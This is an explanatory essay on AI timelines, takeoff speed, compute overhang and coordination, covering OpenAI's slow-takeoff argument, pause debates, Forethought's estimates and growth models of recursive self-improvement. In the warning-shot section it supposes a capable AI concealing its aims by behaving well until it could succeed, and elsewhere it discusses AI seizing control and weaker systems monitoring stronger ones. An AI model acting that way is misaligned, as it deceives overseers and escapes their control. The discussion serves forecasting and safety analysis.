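# How timelines, takeoff speed and coordination shape the arrival of advanced AI

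## What the three variables are and how they are measured

Timelines, takeoff speed and coordination are three variables researchers use to describe how the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence might go. A *timeline* is the time from now until AI reaches a named milestone, such as writing all of a company's software. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and takeoff speed is how long it takes. *Coordination* means that developers or governments act on a shared rule about AI development, by agreement or by law. This vocabulary developed over six decades, through one early paper, one widely read book and many arguments on blogs and forums, and much of it is still loosely defined. For example, one person may use "slow takeoff" to mean five years and another may use it to mean a century.

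### Timelines

A timeline is only meaningful if it specifies a milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of human labour. Part of the gap arises because full automation depends on economic deployment as well as capability. Wording also matters, since different framings of the same milestone can move the estimate by ten to fifteen years.

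*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra used the term this way in a 2020 forecast, one of several predecessors that the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes a more measurable definition from Cotra: software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. An increase from 3% a year to 30%, for example, would cut the economy's doubling time from about 23 years to a little over two and a half. Because the definition assumes adoption wherever it is profitable, AI could meet it years before the effect appeared in growth statistics.

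Other milestones track how much of AI research AI can do by itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has defined several that now come up often in the debate. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes an *Automated Coder* (AC) as AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model has a stricter test, in which a present-day AI company loses all its human coders and the AI can use 5% of the company's compute (its chips, data centres and electricity). The system is an AC if coding goes as fast as it would have with human coders and no AI. The compute limit excludes a system that could replace the engineers only by using all of the company's compute.

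A *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) must also have what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. Using 1% of the company's compute, it must match a research staff whose members are all as good as the company's best researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes SAR as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI.

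*Top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, including those far from AI research. The AI Futures Project expects that such a system, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do all those jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them at once using half the country's AI-relevant compute. *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) is a higher level, at which the AI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional.

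Nobody can run these tests, because no company will dismiss its engineers for an experiment, so forecasters use proxies. One is the *time horizon* published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. They prefer *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it, and also extrapolate revenue.

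Even when forecasters agree on all these definitions, the date they give depends on the milestone. In forecasts made on the same day in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought that SAR would probably arrive during 2027, but put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

### Takeoff

The idea of takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good concluded that such a machine could design a better one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The usual term today for AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help more, is *recursive self-improvement*.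 *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the term's popularity to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Good did not say how long the process he described would take. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to the point when a machine is radically superintelligent. Between the two is a point he calls *crossover*, after which the system's own work, rather than people's, drives most of its further improvement.

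Bostrom's scale is easy to understand, but other writers divide fast from slow differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers, count months as fast and years as slow, so they would call a six-month takeoff fast and a five-year takeoff slow, while Bostrom would call both moderate. They also offer a second possible endpoint for takeoff, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. Defining the endpoints is a bigger problem than choosing the labels, because people can disagree for years about whether a given system is "human-level".

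In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining takeoff speed by economic growth, which avoids having to judge intelligence. As AI Impacts, a research group, reports it, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over a full four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Even a slow takeoff by this definition would therefore involve growth far faster than any in modern economic history.

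AI Impacts looked for the same pattern in the past, where world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one such jump between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Even the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff by this standard.

Output is measurable, but it may not track progress in AI. In his debate with Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky said he expected growth of about 5% a year until AI abruptly ended human civilisation, with no economic boom beforehand. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises a different problem, which is that steady growth in AI can make world output accelerate suddenly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI produces a thousandth of world output, that this part grows fivefold every year, and that everything else grows by 3%. Late in the fourth year, world output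 begins its first one-year doubling, having risen by only about half over the previous four years. That is a fast takeoff on Christiano's test, even though AI's growth rate never changed, because a small sector has overtaken a large one.

Many recent forecasters instead measure the time between two milestones, the *takeoff period*. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose work Astral Codex Ten discusses in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, measures from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He expected this to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The AI Futures Project usually measures from AC to ASI. These are different intervals, so an estimate of one is little help in estimating the other.

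The choice of starting point can also make a takeoff look slower than it is. Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence that people who expect "artificial general intelligence" within a year or two often mean something fairly mild by it. Starting from this easier, earlier milestone makes the interval to superintelligence longer, even if nobody has changed their mind about how AI will develop.

### Continuity, diffusion and arrival

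Speed is separate from continuity, since progress can be fast without any sudden jump. Astral Codex Ten compares Davidson's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. A discontinuity is a large, sudden jump above the earlier trend. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map arguments about AI risk, describes two ways one might happen. Adding a last missing component could make the rest of a system work all at once. Or there could be a *compute overhang*, meaning that far more compute is available than AI development has been using, which would let developers scale up a new system immediately.

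The same post treats an intelligence explosion as a further, separate question. In its summary of well-known positions, Yudkowsky expects both an explosion and a discontinuity, Christiano expects an explosion without a discontinuity, and the economist Robin Hanson expects neither. Yet Hanson still foresees an economy that doubles every few weeks or months, so a person can reject the intelligence explosion and still predict changes that most people would call fast.

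*Diffusion* is the spread of an existing AI capability into actual use, and the thing people most often mistake for takeoff. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separate "capabilities takeoff speed" (how quickly AI improves) from "impact takeoff speed" (how quickly its effect on the world grows). If AI stopped improving tomorrow, takeoff would be over, but diffusion would continue for years as hospitals, factories and ministries worked out how to use what already existed.

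AI capability can also rise with little practical effect. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky gave the example of vaccine design, which he said already took only a day, with bureaucracy causing the rest of the delay. If AI cut that day to an hour, patients would hardly notice. Cotra describes the same pattern in the classic view of fast takeoff, where AI software improves explosively for months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months, weeks or days. She prefers to measure how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year.

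Cotra measures takeoff by results in the physical world, so she describes people who expect AGI soon but little change for decades as believers in a very slow takeoff. If takeoff is measured by AI capabilities instead, some of those people may expect slow diffusion rather than a slow takeoff. Forecasters who predict a "slow takeoff" therefore need to say which measure they are using.

Finally, when advanced AI arrives and how fast it takes off are separate questions. Consider two invented histories. In the first, AI arrives early but takes off slowly. A company builds an Automated Coder in March 2028, but further progress is hard, and TED-AI does not appear until twelve years later, in March 2040. In the second, AI arrives late and takes off fast. Nobody builds an Automated Coder until November 2039, and TED-AI follows four months later, also in March 2040. A forecast that gave only the date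 of TED-AI would not distinguish between these histories. Early arrival and fast takeoff may still tend to go together in practice. They do in the AI Futures Project's simulations, though Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, is not sure that this is right.

### Coordination

Coordination has no natural unit like the month or the year. The most useful things to know about a rule are what it restricts, whom it covers, and what happens to those who break it.

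One developer's decision to hold back is restraint, and it becomes coordination only when others follow the same rule. Companies can agree among themselves, a government can bind the companies on its territory, and states can bind one another. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, which need the consent of different people. A *common rule* is a limit that binds every developer of the most capable models (the frontier developers). If a rule binds only some of them, an observer could measure its coverage as the share of frontier developers, or of their compute, that falls under it.

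A company that abandons a voluntary pledge risks little beyond its reputation, whereas a binding rule has penalties and some means of detecting violations. Government involvement alone does not make a rule binding. For instance, Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies track how far AI has automated their own research, either through voluntary commitments or through information-sharing agreements that governments facilitate. Those agreements might also carry no penalties.

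That scheme also would not slow anyone down. Many AI rules require reports, tests or safeguards but let developers build the next model as quickly as they can. *Pacing* means deliberately developing AI more slowly than is possible, up to a full pause. A demanding safety test may delay a model that fails it, but only a pacing rule requires slower development.

Pacing also changes the other two variables. A pause before AC lengthens the timeline, while a pause between AC and TED-AI lengthens the takeoff period. Forecasters therefore have to state what pacing they assume. Lifland and colleagues' SAR forecast for 2027, for example, assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

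The table below groups scenarios by timeline and takeoff speed, using arbitrary cut-offs. A timeline is short if AC arrives before 2030, and a takeoff is fast if TED-AI follows within a year. Coordination is a third dimension, so each cell includes scenarios with and without a common rule. OpenAI argued in 2023 that the top-left cell, a short timeline with a slow takeoff, was the safest.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
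|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | AC in 2028, TED-AI in 2040. Without a common rule, each developer sets its own pace for twelve years. With one, the rule may predate AC or come years after it. | AC in 2028, TED-AI four months later. Without a common rule, each developer sets its own pace for those months. With one, governments or companies must agree on it before 2028 if it is to cover the whole takeoff. |
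| **Long timeline** | AC in 2039, TED-AI in 2051. Without a common rule, each developer sets its own pace before and after AC. With one, there are years on either side of AC in which to adopt it. | AC in November 2039, TED-AI in March 2040. Without a common rule, each developer sets its own pace through a four-month takeoff. With one, there are more than ten years to adopt it before AC, and almost no time afterwards. |

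## The arguments that link the three variables

The best-known argument connecting timelines, takeoff and coordination comes from *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's February 2023 statement of its strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant AI systems generally smarter than humans. In it, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that many people at the company thought a short timeline with a slow takeoff was the safest combination.

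He gave three reasons. Developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon. An early arrival would also leave less compute overhang, or spare computing power, so takeoff would probably be slower. And a slow takeoff would give researchers time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe, and everyone else time to adapt.

The main text of OpenAI's statement is mostly about the benefits of a gradual transition, which OpenAI expected would let people try the technology, let legislators write rules, and let the public work out what it wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". But OpenAI also expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition started slowly, and it thought developers would probably have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. The gradual transition it preferred would therefore depend partly on agreement among rivals.

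Other writers have since developed the argument, including some who do not fully accept it. They concede that a long timeline with a slow takeoff would be better than a short timeline with a slow takeoff, since it offers as much time during takeoff and more time before it. But they worry that nobody can get that combination. If waiting brings more competitors and more spare compute, a long timeline will tend to end in a fast takeoff, so getting a slow takeoff would mean accepting a short timeline.

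### What a year is worth

That tradeoff is worthwhile only if time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. Defenders of OpenAI's position think it is, for several kinds of work. They argue that safety researchers can then experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing about them. Legislators usually respond to what they can see, and people learn to use a technology, and to protect themselves from it, by living with it.

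Suppose a burst of effort moves AI forward by a year today. Progress would later slow and recover some of that year, because developers would have already made the easy improvements and because chip factories and investment cannot speed up to match. If the slowdown recovers half a year, and a year shortly before advanced AI arrives is worth twice as much as a year now, the time gained later offsets the time lost now. Both numbers are guesses. Even some people who accept the reasoning think the later gains stopped making up for the lost time around 2020, by which point OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had given researchers something realistic to study.

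*Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* makes a related argument that early safety work has limits. Ten years before the paper, few people had foreseen that large language models would lead the field. If AGI arrives in fifteen years through an equally unexpected method, much of the research on today's systems may not apply to it, and the extra decade will have done little to improve safety.

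Nick Bostrom also argues for saving any pause until late. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) advises moving quickly towards AGI and then, if necessary, pausing briefly before full deployment. He expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system capable of AGI but have not yet deployed it widely, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with their work. He assumes that safety progress would be very fast for weeks or months, fast for around a year, and then slower as the tractable problems run out.

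This differs from the OpenAI footnote because Bostrom's slow period is a deliberate pause, which someone has to choose and be able to keep to, whereas a takeoff might be slow simply because the technology is difficult. His conclusion also depends on counting only people alive today, many of whom will die of age or disease while they wait for the medicine that superintelligence might provide. Counting future generations could justify a much longer wait. His model also assumes the safety windfall, which is plausible but which nobody has measured.

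Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about AI risk, disagreed that early time is worth so little. Altman had sent him a draft of the 2023 statement, and Soares replied in *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond* that if progress in capabilities stopped immediately, researchers would still have many years of useful work to do on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend. Much of that work was finding out what goes on inside existing models. If he was right, researchers in 2023 had not spent enough time studying the systems they already had, and faster progress would have made that shortfall worse.

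### From timelines to takeoff

The overhang argument is that computer chips improve every year, so if the ideas needed for AGI come late, developers will have much better hardware and will be able to scale those ideas up at once. *Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* illustrates this with an alternative history in which researchers publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2032 and use the hardware of the 2030s to reach "GPT-8" by 2035. In reality, the transformer was published in 2017, and a shortage of compute spread the same steps over many more years, so people could get used to each model before the next.

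However, a delay only builds an overhang if chips keep improving during it. If everyone on Earth fell asleep for twenty years, nobody would make chips or have ideas, and takeoff would happen just as quickly as before, only twenty years later. If a century of technical progress instead happened overnight, AGI would arrive as early as it possibly could, and takeoff would last a day. Bringing AGI forward can therefore slow takeoff or speed it up, depending on which advances come sooner.

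In early 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* noted that even 1% of this would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. It also argued that the plan seemed to contradict the footnote. If a large stock of compute makes takeoff dangerous, a company worried about takeoff should not be trying to enlarge it.

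One possible defence is that anything that starts takeoff sooner also makes it last longer. As a reply in the discussion of *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* points out, this assumes a fixed end date. If superintelligence were certain to arrive in 2047, a takeoff that began in 2035 would last twelve years and one that began in 2045 would last two. But more chips could bring the end date forward along with the start.

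Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects the opposite of what Altman expected. Its paper *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two reasons why longer timelines probably mean slower takeoffs. AI can improve AI by writing better software, designing better chips or producing more chips. Software is the fastest of these feedback loops and developers will probably automate it first, so an early takeoff is more likely to run on software and therefore to be fast. The second reason is that if each improvement in AI is hard to make, AGI will take a long time to arrive and a long time to improve afterwards.

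These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different causes of delay. If AGI is late because the problem is hard, later progress will probably be hard too, as Forethought says. If AGI is late because a law held back AI developers while chip makers carried on, there may be an overhang. A forecaster who learns that AGI is still twenty years away should expect a slower takeoff, because difficulty is the most likely explanation. But a government considering a delay cannot assume that imposing one would also slow takeoff.

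### The pause objection

Critics of pausing AI development rely on the second kind of delay. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* sets out their reasoning with the example of a five-year worldwide ban on AI progress that then ends completely. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can train far larger systems than before. AI then advances extremely fast until it is back on its old trend, and the world has missed the years in which it would have learned from the systems in between.

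AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that a pause ends in a sudden jump in AI capabilities only if two things happen. First, developers must suddenly escape the limit, because the government lifts it, a court strikes it down or they find a way around it. Second, progress must then catch up with where it would have been without the pause. If a pause ran from 2027 to 2030, the possible outcomes would range from AI leaping almost at once to the level it would otherwise have reached by 2030, to AI resuming from its 2027 level at the old speed and staying three years behind for good.

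AI Impacts expects partial catch-up after a pause, and gives several reasons why full catch-up is unrealistic. Engineers learn how to run a very large training job by first running a fairly large one. Sales of each model help pay for the next, and visible progress attracts investors and talented staff. A developer that had paused would miss some of this experience, money and talent. As a precaution, the post suggests that governments raise a limit on training gradually instead of letting it expire on a set date.

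*Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that even a partial jump might do no harm, depending on how long developers take to use up the overhang compared with how long takeoff would have lasted without a pause. If takeoff would have lasted two years, and developers need two years after the pause to absorb the extra compute, safety researchers lose none of their valuable time with powerful systems. They lose it only if developers need just a few months, which the post describes as unlikely because a pause would also reduce investment in chips, research and the people entering the field.

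That reply is strongest against a broad pause. Many critics assume that governments would agree at most to a narrower one, which would stop only the largest training runs. Companies would then keep selling their existing models and buying chips to run them. This objection has become more serious since 2023. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes the current shortage of AI chips to the rapid growth of AI agents, which can work for minutes or hours on a single request. A limit on training would leave most of that demand in place.

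Construction times give some protection against a jump after a pause, because nobody could build vast new capacity in the month after it ends. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* found that data centres drawing more than a gigawatt typically take years to build. Meta's Hyperion site has a lead time of four to five years, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two. But a company could switch its existing data centres from serving customers to training a new model much sooner, so a training-only pause still carries a real risk of a jump.

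History offers little evidence about overhangs. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* reports a search for examples, and its answer is "No", although land speed records showed a partial overhang that did not last. In the paper's discussion, a reader proposed the naval treaties signed between the world wars, after which the United States built aircraft carriers very quickly. By the reader's count, which weighted small escort carriers at 30% of a full-sized one, the American carrier fleet grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. The author replied that the available figures on naval tonnage were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten, and that navies grow mainly because of the international situation. The war is surely the better explanation. But the world has hardly ever paused a strategically important technology, so the search had few chances to find an overhang.

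Overhang is only one of the ways a pause could go wrong. Bostrom lists more than a dozen. For example, a pause could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again later, it could drive work into military projects or less cooperative countries, or a temporary ban could become permanent. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer spends part of its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Such a pause gets shorter as the race gets closer, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months.

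### The compute build-out since 2023

Altman's premise about compute can now be checked against more than three years of evidence. There was certainly slack at the start. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to Second Thoughts, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to making chips for AI. The world's AI computing capacity grew a thousandfold between the start of 2022 and the spring of 2026, doubling about every five months. The essay gives the current doubling time as seven months, so growth has presumably slowed a little.

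By 2026 most of the spare computing capacity was gone. AI companies were rationing customers' access, and rents were rising even for four-year-old chips, which owners had expected to steadily lose value. Second Thoughts reports a common expectation that AI will be using most of the world's advanced chip-making capacity by 2030, after which compute could not keep growing at its present rate. Altman was right that rapid development would use up the spare capacity, and a company that discovered a much better method now would find few idle chips to run it on.

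But people also use "overhang" to mean how much more AI companies could get out of the compute they already own by improving their software. In this sense the build-out has made the overhang bigger, because an AI that learned to improve its own algorithms would have a thousand times more hardware to work with than in early 2022. According to a reader's comment on the AI Impacts post, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, probably took about 10,000 chips to train but could run on about eight. Once training finishes, the same chips can therefore run more than a thousand copies of the model.

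This kind of overhang may well matter more. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* concludes that room for more efficient software is the largest overhang and the one developers would use up fastest. In that model, if AGI arrives before investment peaks, extra investment makes takeoff significantly faster. The model is simplified and its result proves little by itself, but it does show that the growth in compute since 2023 could have removed the overhang Altman described and still left the world facing a faster takeoff.

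### From timelines to coordination

Altman also claimed that short timelines make coordination easier. The fuller argument for this rests mostly on the number and character of the companies involved. In 2023 only a handful could build the most capable models, all of them were Western, and most at least acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. Training took so much compute that everyone could see who was doing it. Given more time, new firms would catch up, employees would leave to found competitors, and Chinese developers might build equally advanced models.

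This has happened more slowly than the argument suggested, and after three years of waiting the frontier was still not crowded. Second Thoughts counted five companies that had been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model required, and judged in May 2026 that two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, were ahead of the rest. It estimated that Chinese developers were about eight months behind and relied on American models enough that a slowdown in the United States might slow them too.

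Capabilities below the frontier are getting cheaper. In a later statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI estimated that the cost of a given level of AI ability had been falling by a factor of 40 each year. Second Thoughts uses a factor of ten. On either estimate, many more organisations can afford a particular capability within a year or two of its first appearance, while the newest models keep getting more expensive. A rule about who may build the world's most capable model would therefore still have to cover only a few companies, but a rule to keep a specific dangerous ability out of circulation would have to cover more every year.

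Having few competitors does not guarantee agreement. Two companies that are nearly level may find it harder to hold back than one company with a comfortable lead, because each fears losing customers and staff to the other.

The opposing argument is that institutions take time to build. In Forethought's 2027 scenario, advanced AI arrives when there are no binding international agreements on AI and most governments have barely begun to use it. By 2035, officials would have years of experience with AI at least as capable as today's, and there would be more safety researchers and a better understanding of the problem. But Forethought thinks China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead by 2045, so any common rule would have to bind two rival powers instead of a few companies under one government.

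Waiting therefore seems to strengthen institutions but make the agreement they need harder to reach. How much each effect matters depends on how long the wait is. Over ten years, American companies might well keep their lead, and the main problem would still be competition among them, but nobody can assume this over thirty years.

### From takeoff to coordination

A slow takeoff might help coordination by producing *warning shots*, which are serious but survivable AI incidents that reveal a larger danger. If AI improves gradually, the argument goes, moderately capable systems will fail visibly before anyone builds a system whose failure would be catastrophic. These failures will give companies and governments that had doubted the danger evidence of it, and they will then agree on a rule in time to put it into effect. If takeoff lasts only weeks, the first convincing incident may itself be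 catastrophic.

Forethought adds that, besides giving institutions warning, a slow takeoff makes them more likely to have capable AI systems that are still under control. They could use these systems to analyse the situation and work out solutions. Trusted weaker systems could also monitor stronger ones, though this works less well when each generation is far more capable than the last.

Critics dispute every step of the warning-shot argument. Early incidents may be so minor that people treat them as ordinary product defects, as they do driverless car crashes. More capable systems may produce no incidents, because an AI that was working against its developers and could plan would have reason to behave well until it could succeed. Only a narrow range of systems in between might be able to do something alarming without being competent enough to wait.

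People may also respond badly to an alarm. Bostrom notes that campaigners lose credibility if they call for a pause, nobody pauses, and no catastrophe follows. He also fears that efforts to win a pause could draw states' attention to AI's strategic value and intensify competition between them. An incident that showed what AI could do might have the same effect, especially if it happened in a rival country.

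Commercial pressure is perhaps the most serious difficulty, because it grows with the extra time that is supposed to help. Over a five-year takeoff, AI products would become increasingly profitable. Investors expect returns, customers come to depend on the technology, and companies that delay a release lose business to those that do not. Competitors also have time to catch up, which shrinks any lead that a careful company might have used to work on safety. In a takeoff of a few weeks, most competitors would be too far behind to catch up.

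Nobody has shown which of these effects is larger. Much depends on which part of takeoff is slow. Extra months just before AI becomes very dangerous come when the evidence is clearest and researchers have the most relevant systems to study, while extra years earlier on mostly give companies longer to compete over less dangerous products. OpenAI expected the critical moments to be slow partly because developers would agree to slow down. That reasoning becomes circular for anyone who also expects a slow takeoff to produce the agreement.

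### Three rival positions

People who think long timelines are safer start from the fact that alignment is still unsolved. Alignment research builds on earlier results, and adding researchers cannot speed some of it up much. A longer wait gives a new generation of researchers time to train and governments time to understand the technology. On this view, accepting OpenAI's argument means trading a definite benefit, years of preparation, for an uncertain one, since no company can simply choose a slow takeoff. If takeoff speed depends mainly on the technology, a developer that hurries towards AGI in the hope of a slow takeoff may just get there sooner and less prepared.

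Others favour long timelines with a fast takeoff, the reverse of the OpenAI position. They want plenty of time to solve the technical problem in advance, followed by a takeoff too short for a damaging race. If one project finishes far ahead, it has no need to cut corners, and the world avoids a lasting contest among AIs. But everything has to work the first time, on a system that nobody has been able to study, and whoever controls the winning project is left with enormous power. Only someone who fears competition more than either of those things would prefer this plan.

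On the most pessimistic view, a slow takeoff also ends badly unless people use the extra time. In his comments on Altman's draft, Soares doubted that releasing a series of weak systems would do much to smooth out the sharp changes he expected. He also thought that problems humanity has only one chance to get right would take far more than this to solve, and that none of the leading developers was on course to do what was needed. Another version of the argument supposes that AI accidents get steadily worse over ten or twenty years. If each developer still gains by continuing, none of them stops, even though all can see the danger growing. A slow takeoff gives companies and countries more time to act, but it doesn't give any of them a reason to stop first.

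### Forethought's comparison of three timelines

Forethought's January 2026 note is unusual in putting numbers on some of these arguments. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, to find out in which of them a person's efforts would do the most good. That depends partly on how well each world would otherwise turn out.

They think AI is less likely to seize control from humans if it arrives later, because takeoff would probably be slower, more people would have worked on the problem, and society would know more. The main counterargument is that today's methods may be unusually safe, because current models learn from human writing and so pick up a good understanding of human values. A later method might lack that advantage. The note gives no probabilities for this part of the comparison.

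The numbers concern a second question, which is how likely humans are to reach a future close to the best possible if they keep control. Mia and Will, who wrote the note, each estimated four probabilities for each date and multiplied them together. They estimated each probability on the assumption that the conditions in the rows above it had been met.

| Forethought's estimates (Mia / Will) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
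|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other great catastrophe, such as war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Society reflects well on its values, and groups with different values reach good bargains | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
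| **Combined score** | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Mia and Will both give 2035 the highest score. Mia's score for 2035 is 29% higher than her score for 2027 and 93% higher than her score for 2045. Will's is 54% higher than for 2027 and 58% higher than for 2045. However, Mia's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which would reduce her 93% to roughly 75%.

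Early arrival scores worse mainly because a rapid takeoff makes it easier for a small group to seize power. Assuming the United States dominates, Mia put the risk of a coup there at about 22% in the 2027 scenario, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. Late arrival also scores worse, mainly because the authors expect China to have more influence by then and think extreme concentration of power is much more likely under Chinese dominance. Mia put China's chance of an overwhelming lead at 10% in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. Readers who disagree with that political judgement about Chinese dominance could reasonably rank the dates differently.

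The note also argues that the years before superintelligence may be especially dangerous, which people who favour waiting often overlook. AI could help someone engineer a pandemic before it is good enough to help prevent one, and great powers may be tempted to fight while the outcome of the race is still open. Each additional year before superintelligence therefore adds risk, but by Forethought's estimates the effect is small. The chance of avoiding such catastrophes falls by only two or three percentage points between 2027 and 2045, and keeping it at its 2027 level would raise the 2045 scores by about 2% or 3%.

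All these figures are judgements, and the authors describe many of them as "illegible guesses", meaning that they cannot fully explain how they arrived at them. The two authors' scores also differ more from each other than they do between dates. Mia's score for 2027 is nearly five times Will's, while each author's best date scores less than twice as high as their worst. Before the exercise, they expected later arrival to score higher. Afterwards, they wrote that a slightly different model, or the same one on another day, could easily have put 2027 first.

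## Growth models of how fast AI could improve itself

Forethought expects an early takeoff to be fast because AI can improve its own software faster than anyone can build better chips. But ideas get harder to find as research goes on. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping progress steady has taken more and more researchers. Economists have growth models that describe this, and AI researchers have adapted them to study what happens when AI systems do the research.

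### The software feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop through which AI could improve itself. Its authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. In the paper, "software" means everything that improves AI without more chips, including algorithms, code, training data and the way a company organises its research.

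Suppose a company runs many copies of an AI that can do its research. The copies find a better way to train or run models. The next model is then more capable, or needs less compute to run, so the same chips support more copies. This better or larger workforce finds the next improvement, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle can be short because a company can put a new model to work almost immediately.

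The AI workforce could be enormous from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, while frontier companies currently employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models, but it could easily cost more.

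A larger research workforce does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that it would not if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough. A one-time increase in the number of researchers produces only a one-time increase in the speed of research. Progress keeps accelerating only if the workforce grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty.

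### The growth equation

Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software and *E* for the amount of research labour, counted in effective researchers. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation, which amounts to this:

growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

The growth rate is a percentage of software's current level. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.5, doubling the workforce makes software improve about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each further 1% improvement takes twice as much work once software is twice as good.

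As long as people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. After full automation it depends on the software, because a model that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. So *E* equals *A* multiplied by some constant, and putting this into the equation gives:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

where *c* is another constant. Each time software doubles, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the extra difficulty divides it by 2^β. Researchers call the ratio λ/β the *returns to research effort*, or *r*. If *r* is below 1, difficulty wins and progress slows down. At exactly 1 the two cancel and progress continues at a steady rate. Above 1, labour wins and each doubling comes sooner than the last.

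The table works through one case of each, with β set to 1 and a first doubling that takes six months.

| | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for a 32-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***r* = 0.5** (λ = 0.5) | 6 months | 8.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 67 months |
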